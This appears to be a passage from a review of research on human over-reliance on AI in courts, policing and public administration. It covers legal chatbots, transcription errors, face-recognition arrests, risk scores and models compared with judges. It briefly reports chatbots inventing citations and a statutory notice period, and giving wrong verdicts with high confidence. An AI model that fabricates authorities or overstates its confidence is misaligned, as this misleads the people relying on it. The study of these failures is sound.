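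A confident tone also doesn't help to separate good answers from bad. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three systems on 60 cases on Indian contract law through their ordinary consumer interfaces. Each system had to give a verdict, a statutory authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The main measure was the share of all 60 cases in which a system gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9, which was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Dividing the same count by the number of wrong verdicts instead shows what share of the errors a user would miss by checking only answers with a confidence below 9.

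| System | Wrong verdicts (of 60) | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 100% |

All three systems did worst on ten cases about specific performance, a remedy that India's parliament reformed in 2018. In one of them, Perplexity made up a seven-day period, although the statute requires 30 days' notice. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training text outweigh the newer statute, but they could not test this from outside the systems. They also acknowledge that telling each system to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict may have inflated the scores.

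The same study surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who reported several encounters with invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and those who reported none rated it at 2.8. A bad experience may make students careful, but it is equally possible that careful students find more fakes, because a student who never looks up a citation will rarely discover that it is invented. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, and students' accounts of their habits may differ from what they do. About 82% knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, yet 53% said they only "sometimes" verified AI output.

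A worried user may ask the chatbot to check its own answer. The reply comes from the same process that produced the error, in a conversation that already contains it, so reassurance is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Karp and colleagues tested something close to this by giving GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis and asking it to grade the three failed exam judgments.

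| Author of the judgment | Examiners' total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Examiners on legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o on legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o was given the correct analysis, which an ordinary user would not have, and still approved judgments that the examiners would have disqualified. This is not a direct test of self-checking, because GPT-4o was grading other models' work, and it is now an old model.

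A second opinion from a differently built system is more informative. When Demir accepted one model's answer only if another type of model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Trials with planted errors

Most of this evidence shows that generated text can mislead, not whether professionals follow it when it is wrong. The best trials on that second question come from medicine.

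*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

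Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups does not measure over-reliance alone. Some doctors may have over-relied on ChatGPT and been misled by wrong advice, while others may have ignored that advice and lacked the help that correct advice gave the comparison group.

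A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that the first effect is real. Seventy-two doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may have helped partly by giving doctors new information, but the most likely explanation is that doctors who didn't see them accepted errors they were able to catch.

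Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the trial did not include planted errors, and copying would have been hard to detect if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway.

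The effect in law probably runs in the same direction but differs in size. Like judges, the doctors were trained professionals who could consult other sources and were free to ignore the advice. But they read short recommendations about cases with an agreed diagnosis, whereas a draft judgment is longer, takes more time to check and often concerns a question with no agreed answer. The trials also did not compare fluent text with a bare score, so they cannot show that generated advice is harder to resist than older kinds. In the groups given flawed advice, half of the recommendations contained an error, so attentive doctors had far more chances to become suspicious than a judge whose assistant errs once in fifty drafts.

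## How does over-reliance arise with speech and image recognition?

Over-reliance on speech and image recognition often arises because people take the output for fact and so see no reason to check it. This failure to check is the weak form of automation bias. A transcript looks like a record of what a witness said, and a reported face match looks like a statement of who is in the photograph, but both are estimates by software. A judge who opens a generated draft, by contrast, usually knows that it is a proposal.

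Speech recognition software identifies the sounds in a recording and uses patterns learned from a large body of recorded speech to predict the most likely words. When the sound is unclear, it still tends to produce a plausible sentence. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) tested CrisperWhisper on recordings with 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. The software produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. A human transcriber would normally write "inaudible", which warns the reader.

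### Errors that look right

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

According to Harrington and colleagues, the best speech recognition systems had word error rates of 20% to 30% in 2005, and today's leading systems average about 4.4%. The leading system still gets 5% to 12% of words wrong when people speak spontaneously, as most witnesses do. The word error rate also treats all errors as equally serious. If a suspect says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have an error rate of 25%, but only the second contradicts his alibi.

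Harrington and colleagues therefore examined the errors individually. They used five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men with regional accents from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with individual microphones. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and 59% of these errors replaced one word or phrase with another. About half of these substitutions made no sense in context, as when "You support Leicester" became "You sport less time", so an attentive reader could spot them. But 26.5% made sense, sounded like the original and changed its meaning, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that". By these figures, there were roughly three such errors per minute of speech.

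Most of the other errors were omissions, including one eleven-second gap. Speech recognition systems can also hallucinate, adding passages that nobody spoke. Harrington and colleagues found only one similar error, a 15-word utterance that appeared twice. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) warns that hallucinations could distort testimony, and notes that evaluations still rely largely on word and character error rates.

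The Bradford and Leicester study had no speakers of standard English for comparison, so it can't show how much the accents mattered. In 2023, Harrington found worse performance for speakers of West Yorkshire English than for those of Standard Southern British English. In the Bradford and Leicester study, the software had particular trouble with names and religious terms. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16, and turned "Khalsa Panth", a term for the Sikh community, into "Khartoum". If an asylum office used such a system, an official who read only the transcript might conclude that an applicant did not know his own religion.

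Police recordings are even harder to transcribe. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), a study of body-camera footage, reports difficulty identifying speakers who talk over each other and transcribing noisy exchanges with many interruptions. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, describe a system that drafts police reports from such recordings. Several of them work for Axon, which sells body cameras, so independent tests would be better evidence of the system's accuracy. The reports can contain errors from both the transcription and the language model. The officer was present and can check the draft against his memory, but the draft may also influence what he remembers. Speed is one attraction of these tools, but a study by Adams and colleagues, cited in *From Weapons to Events* (2026), found that AI did not make police report writing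 faster.

### Listening again is an imperfect check

People who read a transcript while listening to the recording tend to hear the words they read, an effect that resembles anchoring. Comparing the two is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. In a pilot study that Harrington and colleagues describe, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was good. Harrington and colleagues, who have extensive training in phonetics, also missed several errors in their own first rounds of review and needed several drafts of each transcript.

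Checking the transcript of a three-hour hearing against the recording takes at least three hours. Transcribing it from scratch would take a person 12 to 30 hours, since transcription usually takes four to ten times the length of the recording. A reviewer in a hurry will probably replay only the passages that look odd and miss the most misleading errors, which are in passages that look normal.

### From a recording to a ruling

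This case is hypothetical, but its transcription error is the real one from Bradford and Leicester. An injured roofer sues his employer, and a lawyer asks the supervisor whether he looked at the safety report before sending the man onto the roof. The supervisor answers, "I did look at that."

| Stage | What it contains | What a checker would probably compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | "I did look at that" | |
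| Transcript | "I didn't look at that" | The recording, if anyone plays it |
| Summary | The supervisor had not looked at the safety report | The transcript |
| Ruling | The supervisor admitted that he ignored the safety report | The summary or the transcript |

The clerk can catch the error by playing the recording, but the sentence looks normal, so she has no reason to. She then has a generative assistant summarise the transcript. A careful reader of the transcript might have wondered whether "didn't" was a misheard "did", but the summary paraphrases the sentence and removes that clue. When the judge follows the draft ruling's reference back to the transcript, she finds the sentence and reasonably concludes that the draft is accurate. Once the transcript has become the source for the summary, every later check compares one text with another, not with the recording.

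Parts of this chain already exist. Britain's Ministry of Justice uses Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise probation meetings. Harrington and colleagues note that staff may check only the summary, and that the ministry publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved but no measure of accuracy. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists transcribing witness and victim interviews among the possible uses of language models in policing, so the chain could also begin in a police station. The European Commission considers plain transcription of court hearings not to be high-risk, but in the roofer's case a single misheard word determines who is held at fault.

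### What a face search returns

Each candidate that a face search returns has a similarity score, which measures how close two sets of numbers are and is not a probability. *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by Robert Dillon in a lawsuit over his arrest in Florida, gives the example of a 93% score, which does not mean a 93% chance that the candidate is the suspect. That chance also depends on whether the suspect is in the database and how many other people in it look like him.

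Large databases contain many lookalikes. FACES, a Florida police database, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Even at a setting strict enough to wrongly match only one in a million pairs of strangers, a search of it would be expected to return about 38 images of the wrong people. When Michigan police searched 49 million photographs in the Robert Williams case, they got a list of 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, Williams, and Detroit police arrested him although he was innocent.

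### When officers treat a candidate as a match

According to Dillon's complaint, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States have followed incorrect face recognition results. His own arrest began with grainy footage of a man who tried to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from where Dillon lived. He alleges that the investigating officer knew that the suspect was a regular customer and that a licence plate database did not place Dillon's vehicles in the area, but left these facts out of the warrant application. If these allegations are true, lack of time is a poor explanation for the omissions, because the officer applied for the warrant almost nine months after the incident.

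*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that officers treated possible face matches as probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest, rather than as leads to investigate. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail and accuses police in North Dakota of the same mistake. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone. A federal judge let the case proceed in November 2026, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026).

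Written rules did not prevent these arrests. The police departments in the Jacksonville Beach and Osorio cases reportedly had policies that allowed face recognition matches to be used only as investigative leads. Nobody knows how many false candidates officers reject, so the known cases cannot show how often over-reliance occurs. Some of the officers might also have been just as careless with an anonymous tip.

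Police often try to confirm a candidate by showing a witness a photo lineup, which usually contains the suspect and five "fillers", people known to be innocent. According to Dillon's complaint, a witness picked the software's false match in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests. Such a pick is weak confirmation because the software selected the suspect for his resemblance to the person in the footage, and the fillers may look much less like that person.

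*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 104 students. Each student learned a man's face by sorting photographs, then viewed six-photo lineups. Some lineups replaced the man with the person whom face recognition software ranked as his closest lookalike.

| Images searched for the lookalike | Students who picked the lookalike | Students who picked a given filler, on average |
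|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 8.5% |

With the largest collection, students picked the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler, and real police databases are a thousand times larger. The students had memorised faces from photographs rather than witnessing a crime, so the exact rates may not apply to real witnesses. In such a case, the police, rather than the witness, over-rely on the machine when they count the witness's choice as independent evidence. The witness may not know that a machine was involved. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids lineups in these cases unless police have other evidence against the suspect.

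### How a suggestion changes face matching

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without a machine's suggestion. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched, mixed with some genuine matches. The reviewers did not see the software's answers, so the experiment measured their ability to catch errors rather than automation bias. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches that the software made only at looser settings and 21% of those it made even at much stricter settings.

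A stricter setting improves the tool but also makes it harder to supervise, because the only false matches left are the closest lookalikes. It is still safer overall. It produces about a hundredth as many false matches, and reviewers miss them about two and a half times as often, so about one-fortieth as many get past both the software and the reviewer. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. If two reviewers erred independently, both would accept about 4% of the hardest pairs (0.21 × 0.21), but a pair that fools one person is more likely to fool another, so a second reviewer would help less than that figure suggests.

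Seeing the software's answer makes its errors harder to catch. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found in three experiments that wrong on-screen labels made people less accurate at matching faces. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how seeing a simulated system's answers changed each person's judgments. Their 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces alone, then again after seeing the system's answers. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

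The system's answers raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. On the six pairs of faces that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31% when people had seen the faces for ten seconds and by about 45% when they had seen them for two or five seconds. The difference between these time limits was not statistically significant, and six pairs are too few to show whether viewing time matters. People who had been guessing were the most likely to switch to the wrong answer. Participants also under-relied on the system, since they would have scored 92.3% by accepting all its answers.

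How the software presents its answer may also affect over-reliance. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that people were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only the system's decision. When they saw only the decision, they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

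These experiments used single pairs of faces, but police usually work from lists. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a photograph of a robber and three candidates, none of them the robber, with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar to the robber, but they were no more likely to identify him as the robber. About 74% wrongly identified one of the three. In a second task, a randomly assigned note said that one candidate had committed similar crimes. This had a stronger effect, and that candidate received 51% of the identifications. The two tasks used faces of different races, so they do not show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score.

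The participants were not professionals, but professionals can also over-rely on these systems. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the order of fingerprint search results. Examiners more often declared a match with the print at the top of the list, whether or not it was the correct one.

### Who can check, and who can object?

A single database search can expose an invented case in a draft ruling, but finding one wrong word in a transcript may mean listening to the whole recording, if the court has kept it. With a face match, looking at the two photographs again may only repeat the mistake. Police need other evidence, such as where the matched person was at the time. Osorio's charges were dropped after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

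Transcripts are easier for the affected person to contest than generated drafts or face matches. The roofer's supervisor knows what he said and can ask the court to play the recording, although he may not see the error until it appears in the ruling. The parties normally do not see a judge's generated draft. A suspect usually learns of a face match after the arrest, if police disclose it.

In an Ohio murder case against a man named Tolbert, a face search returned several people, and police applied for a warrant without telling the judge they had used the technology, according to the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group that supported the defence. The police called the result an "identification", so the judge had no chance to question the software's reliability. The trial court excluded the evidence from the search, but an appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 (ACLU of Ohio,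 *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*).

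## What do experiments on legal and official decisions show?

Known wrongful arrests prove that officials sometimes accept a machine's error, but they do not show how often this happens. Experiments can measure the frequency because researchers decide or record what the machine recommends. The results for legal and official decisions are mixed, and several careful studies found no automation bias.

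### Judging a defendant before or after the machine

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials who use such systems normally see the machine's rating first, then confirm or change it. The experiments tested whether people make better decisions if they judge the case before seeing the rating.

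In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain, nearly all without a legal background, read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system, whose answers the researchers had fixed, rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first. Both groups could answer "high", "medium" or "low".

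| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Adopted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who had already seen the wrong rating were 29 percentage points less likely to judge the case correctly. Judging the case before seeing the rating gave little lasting protection, because that group's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once the wrong rating appeared. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating. By subtraction, another 67 answered "medium", which lies between the answer the evidence supported and the machine's rating. This looks more like anchoring than full acceptance of the rating, although some of the 67 would probably have answered "medium" without any advice.

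In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases with clearer evidence, rating the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who saw the wrong AI rating gave an average of 28.2, against 18.1 for those who did not. When the evidence pointed to guilt, those who saw the wrong rating averaged 70.8, against 79.8 for the others. Wrong ratings thus moved judgments by nine or ten points even in easy cases. Correct ratings moved them by only two to four points, and neither difference was statistically significant, although correct ratings had clearly helped in the first experiment.

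About a fifth to a quarter of each group adopted a wrong rating at least once, whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of judging first again disappeared once people saw the AI's answer. The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than the first, because participants gave their own judgments on the 100-point scale but changed the AI's on the three-point scale, which makes the two answers hard to compare.

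The participants had nothing at stake, and nobody told them that the system was right only two-thirds of the time. Officials who use the real RisCanvi agree with it in 96.8% of cases, even though only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This agreement may not reflect severe over-reliance, because many of the ratings that officials confirm may be correct ratings of low risk. Agreeing is also easier than disagreeing, because a second person must approve any change.

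### Advice that matches a stereotype or a hunch

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in public-sector decisions in the Netherlands and did not find it. In their first study, 605 people made a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

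A second study, with 904 people, found the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought were expected.

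These studies found no automation bias, but that result depends on their measure, which compares how often people follow an algorithm with how often they follow a human expert. If people followed wrong predictions from each source 40% of the time, the comparison would show no automation bias. The studies are therefore good evidence that the word "algorithm" gave predictions no special authority, but much weaker evidence that people check algorithms well.

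Experiments with other groups also point to selective adherence. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, described by Agudo and colleagues, participants were more inclined to agree with an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Such agreement is not necessarily over-reliance, since an officer might have made the same decision without the advice, but when the recommendation and the officer's intuition are both wrong, the officer may take the match as confirmation.

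Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied staff who screened calls to a US child abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them, which gave them a chance to notice the error.

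### A risk score in real bail hearings

Experiments with invented cases cannot show what happens when a decision has consequences. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in real hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a promise to return or requires a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the hearings.

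The judge's errors are hard to measure because some of them cannot be observed. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the error is on record. But if the judge requires cash bail, nobody can know how that person would have behaved if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Randomisation solves part of it. The share of people who would behave well if released should be about the same in both halves of the trial. Call it *G*. In each half,

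unnecessary cash bail = *G* − share released who behaved well.

Suppose the judge releases 600 well-behaved people per thousand without the score and 590 with it. If *G* is the total number of well-behaved people per thousand, the judge makes *G* − 600 unnecessary bail decisions without the score and *G* − 590 with it. Nobody knows *G*, but it cancels out when the first figure is subtracted from the second, so the score has led to ten more unnecessary bail decisions per thousand.

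The interim data covered 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, so seeing it had some influence. But it did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions for any of the three risks. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation, whereas the formula recommended it in about 36%, so the judge was not simply approving whatever the formula recommended.

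The formula on its own would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, particularly for non-white arrestees. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with wrongful release. For new violent crime, the judge's unaided decisions were better unless a wrongful release counts as nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. Many people would set that ratio much higher, and at higher ratios the data are inconclusive about which was better.

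Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. But it had only a dozen facts about each person, while the judge had held a hearing. Newer models might also do better.

The trial has important limits as a test of automation bias. It took place in one county, the data covered only about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the analysis as an illustration of their method. The trial also contained no planted errors. The score may have helped the judge avoid some mistakes but led to about as many others, leaving the total number of mistakes roughly unchanged.

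Other evidence on judges fits the same pattern. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concluded that risk assessment has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that US judges regularly depart from algorithmic advice and that doing so typically makes their decisions worse. Police officers, by contrast, have followed incorrect advice even when they were supposed to oversee the algorithm and were free to reject its advice. Judges given risk scores may therefore be more prone to under-reliance than to automation bias.

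### Why the results conflict

These studies differ in so many ways that their results do not really contradict each other.

| Study | Who decided | Real consequences? | Advice known to be wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues | 410 laypeople | No | Yes, in a third of cases | Wrong advice lowered accuracy, but few adopted it outright |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 1,509 members of the public and 1,345 civil servants | No | It contradicted other evidence | No more reliance on an algorithm than on an expert |
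| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Hotline staff | Yes | Yes, after a fault | Staff followed wrong scores less often |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge | Yes | No | Slightly more agreement, no change in accuracy |

Whether a study plants errors probably matters most. An experiment with planted errors shows what happens when the machine is wrong. A field trial without them shows the net effect of good and bad advice, which can hide over-reliance. But frequent planted errors, like those in the trials with doctors, may make people more suspicious than they would be of a reliable tool.

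Professional training may change how people respond to advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets changed their answers much less often after advice, and signs of how well a source had been tested affected them more than whether it was an AI or a human analyst. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing an earlier finding that professionals behave no differently. That finding may not hold for judges, who decided the same appeal quite differently from law students in the experiments described below.

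Real stakes could make officials more or less likely to follow a score. Accountability may encourage them to check it, an effect that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes as important for elected judges. But following the score may be easier to defend if a released defendant commits a crime. Officials also work under time pressure and handle hundreds of similar cases, conditions that a short online experiment leaves out.

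The advice in these experiments also differed in form from a generated draft. The bail judge saw a few numbers and a recommendation, and the online participants saw a single rating. None of them had to find a flaw in several pages of argument. Doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed written recommendations, so the modest effects of risk scores on judges are not a reliable guide to the effects of generated drafts.

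### When deferring is the better choice

If a machine is more accurate than an official and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, she should accept all of them. She would then also accept its wrong answers, which count as failures in the experiments above.

Suppose each of 100 claims has two possible outcomes, and a machine decides 90 correctly while an official working alone decides 80 correctly. They disagree on 20 claims, of which the machine gets 15 right and the official gets five. The official gets ten more claims right if she always defers to the machine than if she always follows her own view. Always deferring is the best policy open to her, even though it gives her an over-reliance rate of 100% because she accepts every wrong output. It is not automation bias, because she relies on the machine no more than its reliability warrants.

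The argument fails if she can recognise the kinds of case in which she tends to be right. She should then override the machine in any group of cases where she is right in more than half of the disagreements. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated a rule of this sort for the bail hearings. They found it advisable to follow the recommendation only for people with fairly high risk scores and a warning flag for violence, and even then the improvement was tiny.

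A 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues gives more support to deference. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that the study found a machine-learning model could reduce jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. This model differed from the Dane County score, and the legal question was narrower. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, so the law supplied a measurable standard. Most legal decisions have no such standard, which makes it much harder to establish that the machine judges better.

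### Language models compared with federal judges

To test whether a language model can judge cases, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 students. A military officer had been convicted of aiding war crimes. The researchers varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court. Only the precedent was supposed to matter legally.

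When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and 24 of 25 for the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld it about 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one. Each of these groups had only about eight judges, so the percentages are rough. Across all the versions, GPT-4o, much like the students, followed the precedent, and sympathy did not significantly affect its decisions.

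One possible reason sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions is that the model received little of the relevant detail. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it, so it worked from summaries, which Posner and Saran acknowledge may have omitted subtle cues. They later gave the full documents to four newer models, each at two randomness settings. Four of these eight tests showed an effect of sympathy, one of them in the opposite direction to the effect on judges. The broader result held up better, since most of the newer models still decided more like students than like judges.

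In a later study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 in non-economic damages in a car accident. The judge had to decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which allowed the full amount, or Kansas law, which capped it at $250,000. In some versions, a clear rule required the judge to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be where both parties lived.

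The judges followed the law, as the researchers defined it, in 52% of cases. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on GPT-5 or, in this experiment, on the judges. On these figures, a judge who adopted GPT-5's answer would have followed the law almost twice as often.

An older model in the same study shows why it is risky to defer to a model because of its average accuracy. GPT-4.1 followed the law in 50% of its runs, about as often as the judges. But it was right every time under the looser standard and wrong every time under the clear rule, apparently because it always favoured the state where the parties lived. A judge who relied on it when applying the clear rule would have decided every case wrongly.

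Judges did not see a model's answer in either study, so the studies compare judges with models and do not measure how much judges rely on them. Running one model repeatedly is also more like asking one person many times than asking many judges. The judges had a time limit (50 minutes for the car accident case), which may have made them less accurate.

### Discretion, persuasion and legitimacy

Posner and Saran do not conclude that judges should defer to AI. They argue mainly that what looks like an error may be a proper use of discretion. In the car accident case, the law called for the Kansas cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The gap was larger under the looser standard, which Posner and Saran think allowed more than one answer. The judges took part in the experiment in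 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional.

Discretion cannot excuse a judge who confused the two parties' home states, and Posner and Saran accept that some departures were probably mistakes of this kind. It is also hard to defend judges who favour a sympathetic war crimes defendant without saying so in their reasons, because the losing side cannot contest a reason the judges did not disclose.

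Posner and Saran also argue in *Judge AI* that, because GPT-4o decided like the students, anyone who thinks it judged better than the professionals must also think that the students did. They treat this as decisive, but it assumes that the students did not judge better, which is in dispute. Students might well be better at applying a precedent to a given set of facts and still be worse at the rest of a judge's work.

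Models may also be swayed by some facts that should not matter. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models an invented employment case and changed only the prestige of the company being sued. All five awarded more against the prestigious company, about 1.6 to three times as much, compared with about three times in research on people. The evidence is slight because the study used only ten valid runs per prompt.

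The wording of the task can also affect a model's answer. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to decide as a judge, sympathy had no measurable effect, even if they told the model to consider it, but it did have one when they asked the model to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. GPT-5 was more consistent and followed the law in every run when they reworded its instructions. Even so, if a court were known to rely on one model, a well-funded party could test thousands of versions of a brief on that model and file the most effective one, which it could not do with a human judge.

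The last objection is about legitimacy and would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. Voters and politicians influence who becomes a judge through elections and appointments, and Posner and Saran doubt that people would accept judgment by a machine they cannot influence in this way. They can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Those judges would be in the same position as the people in Agudo and colleagues' experiments who saw the machine's answer first.

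## How do judges use generative assistants, and with what effect?

Posner and Saran compared judges with language models, but none of their judges saw a model's answer. Many judges now see such answers in their work. A survey of US federal judges and a randomised trial in Pakistan's trial courts, both from 2026, provide early evidence of the consequences.

### What US federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. About 62% of the respondents had used at least one of the 12 AI tools listed in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%).

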